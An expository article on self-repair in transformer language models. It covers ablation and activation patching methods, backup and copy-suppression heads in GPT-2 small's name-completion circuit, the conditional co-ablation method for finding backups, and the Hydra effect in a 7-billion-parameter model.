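# Self-repair and error correction in transformers: what happens when a model's internals are disturbed

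## Disturbing a transformer from inside, and measuring how much it recovers

A transformer is the type of neural network behind nearly all of today's large language models. It takes in text as a row of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and produces a score for every token that could come next. Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to work out how the network gets from the text to the scores. Much of its evidence comes from experiments in which researchers change something inside the network while it runs and observe the effect on the output. If deleting a part ruins the answer, the part mattered, and if the answer stays the same, it is natural to conclude that the part did nothing for it.

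A language model can lose a part that was clearly contributing to an answer and still give that answer, because other parts offset some of the loss. Researchers call this self-repair. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) came across it in a 7-billion-parameter model while trying to automate deletion experiments. In *The Hydra Effect*, they warned against reading a weak effect from deleting a part as a sign that the part is unimportant.

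### One token's way through the network

Given the prompt "Honus Wagner professionally plays the sport of", the model should continue with "baseball". It first turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. Each layer then reads the vector for the last token, "of", computes something and adds the result to the vector instead of overwriting it. The vector becomes a running sum of everything the layers have produced at that position. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this sum the residual stream and treats it as a communication channel that all the layers use and that does no processing itself.

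Two sorts of component add to the stream. An attention head copies information from other token positions into the current one, so a head working at "of" can bring over what earlier layers have assembled at "Wagner". Each attention layer has many heads, which work in parallel and add their outputs separately. An MLP layer, a layer of neurons, transforms the stream at a single position without looking at the others. If $z_l$ is the stream after layer $l$, $a_l$ the summed output of that layer's heads and $m_l$ the output of its MLP layer, then

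$$z_l = z_{l-1} + a_l + m_l.$$

After the last layer, the model divides the stream by a measure of the stream's size, which is called normalisation (LayerNorm or RMSNorm, depending on the model). It then multiplies the result by a matrix, the unembedding, to get one score, or logit, for each token in the vocabulary, and converts the logits into probabilities. The layers also normalise the stream before using it as input.

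Since the final stream is a sum, the logit for "baseball" is very nearly one too. If the divisor is held fixed, the logit splits into one contribution from each head, each MLP layer and the original token. But the components are not independent, because later ones read what earlier ones wrote. Whatever a component adds also stays in the stream until something removes it. Elhage and colleagues saw hints that some heads and neurons do the removing, by reading in a direction and writing out its negative. They suspected the reason was a shortage of room in the stream, since a single MLP layer typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions.

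### Reaching in

The simplest way to delete a head is zero ablation, which replaces its output with zeros. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) calls zero an arbitrary value, since there is no reason to expect it to be a component's neutral state. For example, a head might write nearly the same large vector on every input, with small variations that carry the information. Zeroing that head also removes the constant part, which later layers may depend on.

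Mean ablation replaces the head's output with its average over some set of texts. Resample ablation replaces it with the head's output on another text, usually one drawn at random, and averages the effect over many draws. Both keep the network closer to its usual states. But, as *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) points out, they remove only the information that varies across the chosen texts. If every text in the set is a question about an athlete's sport, a mean-ablated head can still signal that the answer is a sport.

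Resample ablation is a special case of activation patching, in which the experimenter replaces an internal activation with the one from another run. The experimenter can choose that run to test what an activation carries. For example, if copying in an activation from a prompt about a footballer changes the model's answer from "baseball" to "football", that activation carried information about the sport. Steering instead leaves the existing activation in place and adds a chosen direction to the residual stream while the model runs, to change what the model does.

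All of these can put the network into a state that no input would produce. This is easy to see with zero ablation and strong steering. Substituting an average can do it too, because if a head's natural outputs lay on a ring, their mean would fall in the empty middle. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) prove in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* that patching can also do this, even though every number it inserts comes from a real run. Suppose the natural activations for one class of inputs fill a disc of radius $r$ around the origin, with one activation at the right-hand edge, $(r, 0)$, and another at the top, $(0, r)$. Patching the first coordinate of the right-hand activation into the top one gives $(r, r)$, which is $r\sqrt{2}$ from the centre, about 41% further out than any natural activation. The argument applies to almost every shape except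 a box aligned with the coordinate axes. Grant and colleagues also measured three popular methods on real networks, and in each the altered states differed from natural states more than natural states differ from each other.

Such a departure is harmless if its direction has no effect on later layers, but harmful if it activates a route through the network that ordinary inputs never use. These cases are hard to tell apart because, as *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) observes, nobody knows beforehand which interventions in a real network succeed for the right reason.

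Ablating a component deletes information about the input, as the experimenter intends. Li and Janson (2024) point out in *Optimal ablation for interpretability* that it also "spoofs" the later layers by giving them a value that fits a different input or contradicts everything else in the stream. To isolate the effect of deletion, they searched for the constant replacement that does the least damage. They tested it on GPT-2 small, an early open model from OpenAI, using the task of completing a sentence with the right name. For the median component, the best constant did 11.1% as much damage as zero ablation, 17.7% as much as resample ablation and 33.0% as much as mean ablation. The best constant does the least damage by construction, but the size of the gap means that most of the harm usually recorded on this task came from false information rather than missing information. However, the later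 layers were free to respond in these runs, so the best constant may partly be the one for which they compensate most fully.

Ablation can therefore overstate a component's importance because of spoofing, or understate it because of self-repair. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) treats zero, mean and resample ablation as doses of the same disturbance, with the data rather than the experimenter determining the size of the dose.

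### Direct effect, total effect and the gap between them

Measuring self-repair takes two quantities. The direct effect of a head is what its output adds to a logit while every other component stays the same. Because logits are sums, researchers can calculate this without rerunning the model, by multiplying the head's output by the part of the unembedding that belongs to "baseball", using the divisor from the normal run. Interpretability researchers call this direct logit attribution. The total effect is how much the logit changes when the experimenter alters the head and lets everything downstream respond.

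One would expect the total effect of a deletion to be at least as large as the direct one, since a deletion takes away the head's own push and may also break later components that relied on it. McGrath and colleagues found the reverse for most layers and prompts in their model. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, turned the discrepancy into a definition:

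$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{logit} - \Delta\text{DE}.$$

$\Delta\text{logit}$ is the change in the logit of the correct next token after the ablation, and $\Delta\text{DE}$ is the change in the head's own direct effect. In the paper's example, a head has a direct effect of 0.5. After resample ablation, the head directly adds almost nothing to the correct token's logit, so $\Delta\text{DE}$ is about −0.5. The logit would also fall by 0.5 if nothing else reacted, but it falls by only 0.2. Self-repair is then −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3, which means later parts of the model have made up for three fifths of the loss.

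Self-repair can also be negative or exceed the full direct effect. If removing the same head lowered the logit by 0.7, self-repair would be −0.2. Rushing and Nanda call this downstream breakage, because later components do worse without the head than they did with it. If the logit instead rose by 0.1, self-repair would be 0.6, more than the head contributed, and the model would predict the token better without the head. Both happen on individual tokens. The signs flip for a head that pushes against the correct token. Removing it should raise the logit, so compensation is negative and does not count as breakage.

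The formula gives only a net figure. A result of zero may mean that nothing downstream reacted, or that some components restored 0.3 while others, deprived of their input, lost 0.3.

We also can't tell from a positive value how the compensation came about. In a toy model from McGrath and colleagues, the output is $y = x + f$, where $x$ is an early component that normally has the value 1 and $f$ is a later one that reads it. In one version, $f$ always equals $-x$, so the output is 0 both before and after an experimenter sets $x$ to 0. In the other, $f$ is 0 when $x$ is normal and 1 when $x$ is missing, so the output is 1 both before and after. Self-repair by the formula is 1 in both versions, but only the second has a backup. In the first, $f$ was already cancelling $x$ (erasure), and the deletion stopped the cancelling (anti-erasure). This kind of cancellation also occurs in real networks.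 *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution* (2023) identifies heads in a four-layer transformer that consistently remove what earlier heads have written, so measuring a head's direct effect can credit it with a contribution that never reaches the output.

*When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues, 2026) separates these contributions. On a name-completion task, it measures the right name's lead over the wrong one, in logits. The drop in this lead equals the direct contribution lost by the damaged heads, minus three terms: the gain from heads that now suppress the answer less, the net response of all other components, and the change in normalisation. The experiments include quantization, which stores a model's weights at lower precision to save memory and is a more everyday kind of damage than deletion. In Pythia-410M, a small open research model, they quantized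 ten heads to 4 bits with deliberately poor settings. The heads lost 1.70 logits of direct contribution, but the lead fell by only 0.54, so the rest of the network had restored about two thirds of the loss.

Larger models recovered less. When Gupta and colleagues ablated enough heads to remove 0.5 logits of direct contribution, the 410-million-parameter model recovered slightly more than the full amount, while the 12-billion-parameter model of the same family still lost about 0.38 logits. This result comes from one task, and they don't claim that all self-repair shrinks with size, but it is a reason not to assume that bigger networks absorb damage better.

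### What counts as recovery

Everything so far concerns how a transformer compensates for a missing or damaged part while computing a single next token. Papers use similar words for two other phenomena, which need different measurements and probably different explanations.

Transformers can be insensitive to small disturbances, which experimenters test by nudging the whole residual stream a short way in some direction, without deleting anything. Stefan Heimersheim and Jake Mendel (2024), in *Activation plateaus & sensitive directions in GPT2*, found that the output of GPT-2 small barely changes at first when the starting point is an activation from real text, but changes immediately when the starting point is randomly generated. Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024), in *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, found flat zones with sharp borders in other model families,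 but none in untrained networks. These studies measure how far the output moves for a push of a given size. They don't measure any component's direct effect, so the self-repair formula doesn't apply. A flat zone around natural activations also doesn't imply that the network would keep working after losing a head, because that loss may move the stream well past the zone's border.

The other kind of recovery happens in the model's behaviour over many tokens. A language model writes one token at a time and reads its own output, so an error in the text becomes part of the input for what follows. McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026), in *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, steered Llama-3.3-70B, a 70-billion-parameter model from Meta, towards topics unrelated to the question. In 3.8% of its responses, the model broke off with a phrase such as "wait, that's not right",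 started again and gave a better answer while the steering continued. This recovery need not involve a backup head or a flat zone, because the model could read its own off-topic words and react to them as it would to any other text. It takes experiments to determine how much of the effect comes from the words and how much from the internal state.

If a network can compensate for damage, a null result from an intervention is hard to interpret. Rushing and Nanda ask whether a head with a high direct effect is irrelevant, or important but compensated for, if the model recovers fully when it is ablated. They think the problem is milder for researchers who only want to know which components belong to the mechanism behind a task. A few components usually matter far more than the rest, and repair is seldom complete, so the important ones still stand out even when ablation understates their effects.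 However, borderline components can be misclassified, and compensation may be total on narrow sets of prompts. Part of the repair may also be an artefact of the experiment, because ablation may create internal states that no input could produce. Rushing and Nanda at first thought self-repair was a purposeful behaviour, but came to suspect that many instances are side effects of those states.

The same resilience would make it harder for an attacker to manipulate a model by tampering with its activations, but also harder for its developers to correct it by steering. McKenzie and colleagues note that the model has no way to distinguish between the two kinds of intervention.

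## Backup attention heads in GPT-2's name-completion circuit

The first known example of self-repair in a language model is from GPT-2 small, on the task of finishing a sentence with the right name. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) tried to list every attention head the model uses for this task. As a check, they deleted the heads that seemed to matter most, and the model still performed the task almost as well as before. The heads that compensated are now the usual test case for methods that look for backups.

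### How the model picks the name

Given "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to", the model should continue with "Mary". Mary is the indirect object, so researchers call the task indirect object identification (IOI). A simple way to solve it is to list the names, drop the one that appears twice and output the one that is left. Wang and colleagues scored the model by its margin, the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". Across 100,000 sentences of this kind, the margin averaged 3.56, and the model preferred the right name 99.3% of the time.

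GPT-2 small has 12 layers with 12 heads each. Wang and colleagues searched for the heads involved in name completion by working backwards from the output, using a technique called path patching. They replaced one head's output with its output on a similar sentence about three unrelated people, and let the change reach only one destination, such as the final logits, while all the other heads kept their normal outputs. Using the logits as the destination showed which heads affect the answer directly. They then used those heads as the destination to find the earlier heads that influence them, and repeated the process. They found 26 heads, which they sorted into seven groups.

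The heads at the start of this chain detect the repeated name. Some attend from the second "John" to the first, and others get the same information less directly. Four heads at the last position, the S-inhibition heads (S for subject), use this information to pass on where the repeated name stood and, with less effect, which name it was. This makes the next group, the name movers, attend less to "John" and put most of their attention on "Mary". A name mover copies whatever name it attends to, and so raises the logit of "Mary". The three name movers are heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0 (9.6 means head 6 in layer 9, counting from zero). When Wang and colleagues passed the vectors of many names through these heads' weights, the input name was among the top five predictions more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

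Two more heads, 10.7 and 11.10, attend to "Mary" but lower its logit. Wang and colleagues called them negative name movers and guessed that they help the model hedge, since confident mistakes incur a high training loss.

### Removing the name movers

Most steps in the circuit had several heads doing the same job, so Wang and colleagues used mean ablation to remove all three name movers at once and see whether they had missed any others. The margin fell by only 5%. They then searched again for direct effects in the damaged model and found that heads that had contributed little before were now the main source of the answer.

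They named eight of these heads backup name movers, choosing heads that belonged to no other group and had an effect above 2%, a cut-off they acknowledge was arbitrary. Four of the eight behave much like ordinary name movers, two attend equally to both names and copy both, and the other two attend mainly to "John". "Backup head" therefore describes what a head does to the output after the removal, and heads with this label may work in different ways.

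Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, repeated the removal with zero ablation and a single sentence template, so their numbers differ somewhat from the original ones. The intact margin was 2.57, and without the name movers it was 2.29, a fall of 0.28. They also removed the backups, alone and together with the name movers:

| Heads removed | Fall in margin, single-head removals added up | Fall in margin, all removed together |
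|---|---|---|
| 3 name movers | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| 8 backups | 0.37 | 0.30 |
| All 11 | 0.67 | 1.30 |

The model can do without either the name movers or the backups as long as it keeps the other group. Removing both has an effect 1.9 times the sum of the separate effects, so deleting the eleven heads one at a time and adding up the results would capture only about half of what the group contributes. For random sets of the same size, the separate effects added up to roughly the joint effect. In *ObserverBench*, Erramilli (2026) found the same kind of dependence when predicting the results of interventions on circuits in GPT-2 small. Estimates that accounted for pairs of components were more accurate on unseen interventions.

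About half of the margin, 1.27 logits, remains when all eleven heads are removed, so something besides the listed backups must be supporting the answer. Measured by direct effect, the name movers add 2.52 logits to the margin in the intact model, the eight backups add 0.57, and the other 133 heads together subtract 0.77. When the name movers are removed, the backups add 1.68 and the other heads add 0.39. The backups' contribution rises by 1.11 logits and the other heads' by 1.17, so slightly more than half of the compensation among the heads comes from heads not listed as backups.

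The response of the backups does matter to the answer, though. After removing the name movers, Gong and colleagues held the eight backups at the outputs they would have had in the intact model, so that they could not react. The margin fell by a further 0.57. The reaction also grows gradually. When Gong and colleagues turned the name movers down in steps of a quarter, the size of the backups' output rose by about 4% at each step, with no threshold at which they switched on. (That would suit Ahmad and colleagues, who read most of the responding heads as counterweights that oppose the name movers all along.)

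### Suppressing a prediction that is no longer there

The 133 other heads include the two negative ones. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023) worked out what these do in *Copy Suppression*, studying head 10.7 on ordinary web text rather than only on the name task. Their opening example is "All's fair in love and". The early layers tend to predict a word that has already appeared, so at "and" the residual stream contains a prediction of "love". Head 10.7 detects this prediction, attends back to the earlier "love" and lowers the logit for "love", which leaves more probability for "war".

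The head's weights support this account. For 84.7% of the tokens in the vocabulary, attending to the token puts it among the ten whose scores the head lowers most. For 95.7%, when the residual stream predicts the token, the head attends to it more than to any other. When McDougall and colleagues removed everything the head does except this mechanism, the mechanism alone accounted for 76.9% of the head's effect on the model's predictions.

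Copy suppression produces self-repair without a backup component. On the name task, the name movers write "Mary" into the residual stream, and the negative heads respond to that prediction by suppressing it. If an experimenter removes the name movers, the negative heads have much less to suppress. The margin loses 2.52 logits of support but also some of the opposition, so it falls by less than it otherwise would. This is the same erasure and anti-erasure as in McGrath and colleagues' toy model, where the later component was already cancelling the earlier one before the removal.

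To check that the name movers control the negative heads, McDougall and colleagues replaced the name movers' output to those heads with output from a sentence containing unrelated names. The two negative heads normally attend to "Mary" much more than to "John", but with the substitute input the difference in attention shrank to 0.08 for head 10.7 and to almost nothing for head 11.10. Wang and colleagues had seen head 10.7 contribute positively to the margin between the two names after the removal. A suppressing head can do this because lowering "John" increases the margin as much as raising "Mary" does.

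To estimate how much of the repair this explains, McDougall and colleagues measured how much the contribution of each attention head downstream of the name movers to the margin changed after the ablation, then summed the changes. The two negative heads accounted for 39% of the total. This figure applies to one task in one model, and it covers only attention heads, leaving out any compensation by the MLP layers or normalisation. Even so, a large part of the best-known case of self-repair comes from heads that were working against the answer, rather than from backups in the usual sense.

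The eight backup heads work differently. McDougall and colleagues found from the weights that when a name mover writes a name into the stream, the backup heads attend less to that name. Without the name movers' output, they attend more to "Mary" and copy it. The model encodes a prediction of "Mary" as the direction in the stream that stands for "Mary" in the unembedding. When McDougall and colleagues removed this direction from the signal that the name movers send to the later heads, most backup heads behaved much as before. Something else in the name movers' output must be controlling them, but the experiments did not identify it. Even the negative heads responded partly to other directions.

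Wang and colleagues suggested that the backups came from dropout, a training method that switches off random parts of the network at each step and so rewards a model for working with parts missing. Dropout may have strengthened the backups, but it can't be necessary for self-repair in general, because the Pythia models were trained without it and McDougall and colleagues found copy suppression in them too, though in a weaker form. Gupta and colleagues' results on name completion also come from Pythia models.

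Copy suppression lowers an undamaged model's overall error, which helps explain why training would produce it. Removing the direct effect of head 10.7 is enough to turn GPT-2 small from slightly overconfident to slightly underconfident. McDougall and colleagues treat better calibration as only one possible reason such heads form. Another is that the heads correct the early layers' tendency to repeat words. On either account, the repair is a side effect of what the heads already do in an undamaged model.

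### Finding a backup by removing what it backs up

Wang and colleagues found the backups because they happened to delete all three name movers together. Gong and colleagues turned this into a method, conditional co-ablation, which they shorten to CoAx. The analyst supplies a primary set $S$, here the three name movers. For every other head $u$, the method measures the effect of deleting $u$ twice, once in the intact model and once in the model without $S$. If $z_0$ stands for the intact model's logits and $z_M$ for the logits after deleting a set $M$, the two effects are

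$$\delta z_u = z_0 - z_{\{u\}}, \qquad \delta z_{u|S} = z_S - z_{S\cup\{u\}}.$$

The score is the growth in the size of the effect:

$$\text{comp}_u(S) = \mathcal{E}(\delta z_{u|S}) - \mathcal{E}(\delta z_u).$$

Each effect is a list of changes, one for each token in the vocabulary. $\mathcal{E}$ reduces this list to a single number by taking the variance of the changes, with each token weighted by its probability in the intact model, and averaging over the prompts. An effect that adds the same amount to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged and gives an $\mathcal{E}$ of zero. Computing $\mathcal{E}$ doesn't require the correct answer. A head scores zero if it is equally important in both states or useless in both. A high score means that the head matters more once the primary set is removed.

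Gong and colleagues prove that some comparison of this kind can be unavoidable. Their proof constructs a small model with a backup $b$ and an irrelevant head $n$. Both have an activation of 1, which deletion sets to 0. Let $q$ be 1 while the primary set is present and 0 when it is gone, and let $w$ be some pattern of logit changes that affects the prediction. The output is

$$z = z_{\text{base}} + \big[\,q + (1-q)\,a_b\,\big]\,w,$$

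where $a_b$ is the activation of $b$. Head $n$ does not appear in the formula at all. In the intact model $q = 1$, so the bracket equals 1 whatever $a_b$ is, and deleting $b$ changes nothing. Deleting $n$ changes nothing either. Methods based on gradients fare no better, because the derivative of the output with respect to $a_b$ is $(1-q)w$, which is also zero. The two heads have the same activation, the same gradient and the same deletion effect, so any score computed from these three must rank them equally. Now remove the primary set. With $q = 0$ the bracket equals $a_b$, so $b$ supplies the whole of $w$ and the output is unchanged. Deleting $b$ as well removes $w$, while deleting $n$ still does nothing. CoAx gives $b$ a positive score and $n$ a score of zero.

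A second result says what the score picks up. Two heads interact if deleting both has a different effect from the sum of deleting each, and the difference is their interaction, $I$. Larger groups can have interactions of their own, beyond those of the smaller groups inside them. Gong and colleagues show that the change in a head's effect once the primary set is gone equals the sum of all its interactions with that set. If the three name movers are numbered 1 to 3, the sum has seven terms:

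$$I_{u1} + I_{u2} + I_{u3} + I_{u12} + I_{u13} + I_{u23} + I_{u123}.$$

CoAx computes the total without measuring any of the interactions separately. On GPT-2 small it takes 283 model evaluations, whereas measuring only the interactions with single name movers takes 567.

### How well it works on GPT-2 small

GPT-2 small has 141 heads besides the name movers, and Wang and colleagues list eight of them as backups. Gong and colleagues ranked the 141 heads and reported the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen backup ranks above a randomly chosen other head, which is 0.5 for guessing. CoAx scored 0.941. The best standard attribution method applied to the intact model, a gradient-based estimate of each head's effect, scored 0.665, and deleting the heads one at a time scored 0.603.

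Most of CoAx's accuracy comes from comparing the intact and damaged models. Ranking heads by their effect in the damaged model alone gave an AUC of 0.758, since heads that were important all along also rank high. When Gong and colleagues subtracted the gradient-based method's score in the intact model from its score in the damaged model, its AUC rose from 0.665 to 0.938. CoAx still reached an AUC of 0.983 when they froze normalisation.

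An AUC of 0.941 is less decisive than it sounds because so few heads are backups. Only four of the eight backups Wang and colleagues identified were in CoAx's top eight, and about six were in its top 20. Some of the other heads in the top eight may be real backups that Wang and colleagues' cut-off excluded, but we can't tell from the ranking.

The choice of primary set matters. Gong and colleagues searched 5,000 random sets of three heads and kept the 16 that best matched the name movers in how much damage their removal did, how much it changed the output, and how deep in the network they were. When these sets replaced the name movers as the primary set, the AUC was about 0.40. So CoAx does not simply find heads that become important after any damage of that size.

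A more difficult objection is that Wang and colleagues identified the backups by removing the name movers, which CoAx also does, so some agreement is to be expected. To address this, Gong and colleagues made a second list without removing any heads. They picked heads that attend to the right name and whose weights copy names, but which contribute little in the intact model. Five heads met these criteria, three of which were on the original list. CoAx identified these five heads with an AUC of 0.983, compared with 0.444 for deleting heads one at a time.

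That answer weakens the case for the method, however, because if measurements on the intact model are enough to draw up the list, the backups can be detected there. Gong and colleagues report another way to find them without removing anything. Ranking heads by how closely the size of their output rises and falls with that of the name movers gives an AUC of 0.93 on the original list, almost as good as CoAx. None of this contradicts the proof, which covers only scores computed for one head at a time from its activation, gradient and deletion effect. The proof also describes a limiting case in which backups are perfectly dormant. GPT-2 small does not quite reach it, since its eight backups already add 0.57 logits in the intact model.

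### When a circuit is incomplete

Backup heads make it harder to claim that a given set of heads explains a behaviour. Researchers usually test such a claim for faithfulness by ablating every head outside the circuit and checking whether the model performs as before. Wang and colleagues' 26 heads kept 87% of the full model's margin, falling short by 0.46 logits. A simpler circuit without the backup and negative heads did better on this test, coming within 0.1 logits of the full model.

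The flaw is easy to see in a model that contains two identical circuits, either of which is enough to produce the answer. One of them alone reproduces the behaviour perfectly and is only half of the mechanism. Wang and colleagues therefore added a test of completeness. Delete the same set of heads $K$ from the circuit $C$ and from the whole model $M$, and compare the average margins $F$ that remain:

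$$\text{incompleteness} = |F(C \setminus K) - F(M \setminus K)|.$$

This gap should be small for every $K$. It was small when the researchers chose $K$ at random or deleted whole groups of heads, such as all the name movers. But when they searched for the most damaging choices, they found sets with a gap of up to 3.09 logits, 87% of the original margin. The circuit was therefore missing a good deal even with eight backup heads included, and the sets that showed this mixed heads from several groups in ways that were hard to interpret.

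*Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) attributes the difficulty to OR structures, in which either of two inputs is enough to produce the result. Existing discovery methods miss part of these structures, though they can fully recover those that need both inputs (AND) or add them up (ADDER). The paper proposes combining two kinds of intervention, corrupting components in a normal run and restoring them in a corrupted one. Corrupting one input to an OR has no effect because the other still works, but restoring either one brings the answer back, so both can be detected.

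Gong and colleagues tested completeness for only one choice of $K$, the three name movers. They deleted these heads from both the circuit and the full model and compared how much the margin fell in each. For a circuit without backups, the two falls differed by 0.47. Adding CoAx's top eight heads reduced the difference to 0.24, better than the documented circuit's 0.30, while adding eight random heads gave 0.50.

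The heads with the largest effects in the damaged model had an even smaller gap, at 0.18, although that ranking is much worse at finding the known backups. A smaller gap is therefore weak evidence that the added heads are the right ones. Gong and colleagues also deleted each method's eight heads along with the name movers and compared the result with deleting the documented backups. The margins differed by an average of 0.99 logits for CoAx, 1.24 for random heads and 1.71 for the largest-effect heads. Even CoAx's match is not close, and its lead over random heads is modest. CoAx does better on the model's full set of probabilities at the last position, where its divergence from the documented removal was 0.17, against 0.47 for random heads.

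### Other models

Backup heads have not been documented outside GPT-2 small, so Gong and colleagues used an indirect test on eight models from six families, including models with 7 and 8 billion parameters. They gave each model the same random sequence of tokens twice in a row. Models predict the second copy largely with induction heads, which find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy the token that followed it. Gong and colleagues deleted each model's four strongest induction heads together with ten heads chosen by CoAx, and measured how much worse the model predicted the repeated tokens.

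In all eight models this did more damage than deleting the same four heads with ten random ones. The ratio ranged from 1.9 in the smallest Pythia model to 22 in Qwen2.5-7B. Random heads are a weak baseline, though, and the heads CoAx picked did more damage than the model's own next-strongest induction heads in only five of the eight. Averaged over the families, the gradient-based method that had scored just 0.665 on GPT-2 small did slightly better than CoAx, with a ratio of 6.9 against 6.7. The test also measures methods by damage, which Gong and colleagues had themselves rejected on GPT-2 small as a way to tell whether a method has found the backups.

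They also tried to predict repair directly, in twelve cases covering four kinds of primary set. For each, they removed the primary set, held one other head at its normal output so that it could not react, and recorded how much further performance fell. CoAx's ranking agreed with this measure of repair in eleven of the twelve cases, but the average rank correlation was only 0.12, so the ranking only weakly predicts which heads will compensate.

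Not every circuit seems to have a compact backup. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) identifies the circuits that four models use for the concept of animacy. A second search, run after each circuit was removed, found almost nothing in the rest of the model that could do the same job. The search would have missed a backup spread over a very large number of connections, so one may still exist.

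CoAx can't be used to explore a model from scratch, because the analyst has to specify the primary set first. The set can be incomplete, since using one name mover instead of three still gives an AUC of 0.94. Including wrong heads does more harm, since adding four unrelated heads to the name movers lowers the AUC to 0.74. In GPT-2 small, the name movers were easy to identify because they write the answer directly to the output, and compensation can't hide a direct effect. For heads that act mainly through other heads, an analyst would have to rely more on total effects, which self-repair can mask.

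## Removing whole layers from a 7-billion-parameter model

Wang and colleagues found their backup heads by testing a small model, trained with dropout, on one kind of sentence. McGrath and colleagues at Google DeepMind showed that a much larger model, trained without dropout, also compensates when it loses all the attention heads in a layer at once. They named this the Hydra effect, after the monster of Greek myth that grew new heads for each one it lost. They concede that the name is not quite accurate, since sometimes only one head becomes more important and the network usually ends up weaker than before.

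### The experiment

The model has 32 layers and follows the design and training recipe of Chinchilla, an earlier DeepMind language model. McGrath and colleagues took 1,209 prompts from Counterfact, a collection of factual statements built to test methods for editing a model's knowledge. Each prompt kept a statement's subject and relation ("Honus Wagner", "professionally plays the sport of") and left the model to supply the object. For each prompt, they tracked the logit of the intact model's top-ranked token minus the average logit across the vocabulary, so that a change that raised every logit equally would not count.

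The researchers measured the direct effect of each attention and MLP layer from the normal run, a method they call unembedding, and the total effect by resample ablation at the last token. They averaged the ablation results over 15 alternative prompts because single replacements gave widely varying results.

McGrath and colleagues combined the two measures by ablating one layer, recomputing the direct effect of each remaining layer, and comparing the results with the normal run. The comparison shows which layers responded to the ablation and whether their direct effects rose or fell.

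In one example, they ablated attention layer 18, which had pushed strongly for the answer. Its contribution fell to about zero. Attention layer 20 then contributed much more than in the intact model, while the other attention layers hardly changed. The MLP layers kept roughly the same pattern across depth, but many of their contributions shrank. In particular, MLP layers that had pushed against the answer pushed less.

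This does not show how much of layer 18's work layer 20 takes over. Layer 20 may replace only layer 18's lost contribution to the logit, or it may also write features that later layers would otherwise have read from layer 18. McGrath and colleagues note that distinguishing these possibilities would require experiments with several ablations at once.

### Why the two measures rank layers differently

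Over the full set of prompts, unembedding and ablation measures of layer importance correlated poorly except in the late layers. The reason depends on a layer's position in the network.

Early layers have almost no direct effect, because they mostly prepare material for later layers. Ablating one still does great damage, so ablation ranks early layers far higher than unembedding does. The last layers have few layers after them to disrupt or to compensate, so the two measures nearly agree. Some layers in between write much of the answer themselves, but the network partly compensates when one is removed. Suppose one such layer adds 2 logits and later layers restore 1.4 of them after it is ablated, while another layer adds 1 logit and later layers restore none of it. Unembedding ranks the first layer higher (2 against 1), but ablation ranks the second higher (1 against 0.6).

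An algorithm that chooses components by their total effect, as McGrath and colleagues had planned, would therefore choose the second layer over the first.

### Taking over and erasing less

The growth of layer 20 and the shrinking of the MLP layers both raise the logit after the ablation, but through different mechanisms. These correspond to the two versions of McGrath and colleagues' toy model, $y = x + f$, in which $f$ is either a backup for $x$ or normally cancels it (erasure). If $x$ normally has the value $u$, setting it to zero raises $f$ by $u$ in both versions, from 0 to $u$ for the backup and from $-u$ to 0 under erasure. Because the increase is the same, distinguishing them requires knowing the value of $f$ in the intact model. A component that pushed against the answer in the intact model, and only stops doing so after the ablation, was erasing.

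In practice, erasure is partial. Rushing and Nanda give the example of an early component that adds $x$ to a logit and a later one that responds by subtracting $0.7x$, for a net gain of $0.3x$. Deleting the first also removes the subtraction, so the logit falls by only $0.3x$. This looks like 70% repair, although no component has taken on a new function. They also point out that opposite signs don't establish erasure, because a third component further upstream could be driving both. The later component has to respond to the earlier one, which an ablation can test.

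Erasure also makes it harder to say what a single neuron means. An MLP neuron that undoes part of what an attention layer writes may have no clear meaning in terms of the text, since it responds to what the model is about to predict. (Attempts to label neurons by the words that activate them would presumably struggle with such a neuron.)

### How much comes back

To get beyond single examples, McGrath and colleagues ablated every layer on every prompt and added up the responses. For an ablation of attention layer $m$ in a network of $L$ layers, the compensatory effect is

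$$\text{CE} = \sum_{l=m+1}^{L} \Delta\text{DE}(a^l) + \sum_{l=m}^{L} \Delta\text{DE}(m^l),$$

where $\Delta\text{DE}$ is the change in a layer's direct effect, $a^l$ stands for the attention layers and $m^l$ for the MLP layers. The second sum starts at $m$ because the MLP layer comes after the attention layer within the same block. They then plotted the compensatory effect against the direct effect that the ablated layer had in the intact model, with one point per prompt, and fitted a straight line.

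Compensation was strongest in the middle layers, where the two responses together restored about 70% of the lost logit. The slope of the line was below one for every attention layer past layer 13, so on average the network did not fully recover from losing any one of them.

The fit was tightest at layer 23, where the line explained 92% of the variance. This figure measures how predictably the later layers compensated for removing layer 23, not how much of the loss they restored. The more the layer had contributed on a given prompt, the more the later layers restored. If they always restored exactly a tenth of the loss, the line would explain 100% of the variance.

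The mix of responses also changed with depth. After ablations of early layers, changes in later attention layers contributed considerably. By layer 22 the MLP response was the better predictor, and at layer 23 almost all of the response came from MLP layers erasing less. The growth of layer 20 is real, but the most regular compensation in McGrath and colleagues' study, which named the Hydra effect, came mainly from reduced erasure and involved hardly any regrowth of heads.

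### Why would a model do this?

Robustness to losing a layer seems like a waste of parameters, because no layer goes missing when a model is in use. The DeepMind model was trained without dropout or stochastic depth, a related method that skips whole layers at random, so neither can explain its robustness.

McGrath and colleagues suggest that training may produce a "natural dropout". Gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts the weights, might occasionally break a component while improving something else. A network with a spare would then lose less performance, so training would favour spares even though they are useless once training ends. They call this a conjecture and did not test it. It could explain why one layer stands in for another, but it explains erasure less well, because an MLP layer that cancels part of a working layer's output does not protect against that layer breaking.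 It also doesn't obviously predict Gupta and colleagues' finding that, across models trained on the same data in the same order, larger models show weaker repair on the name task.

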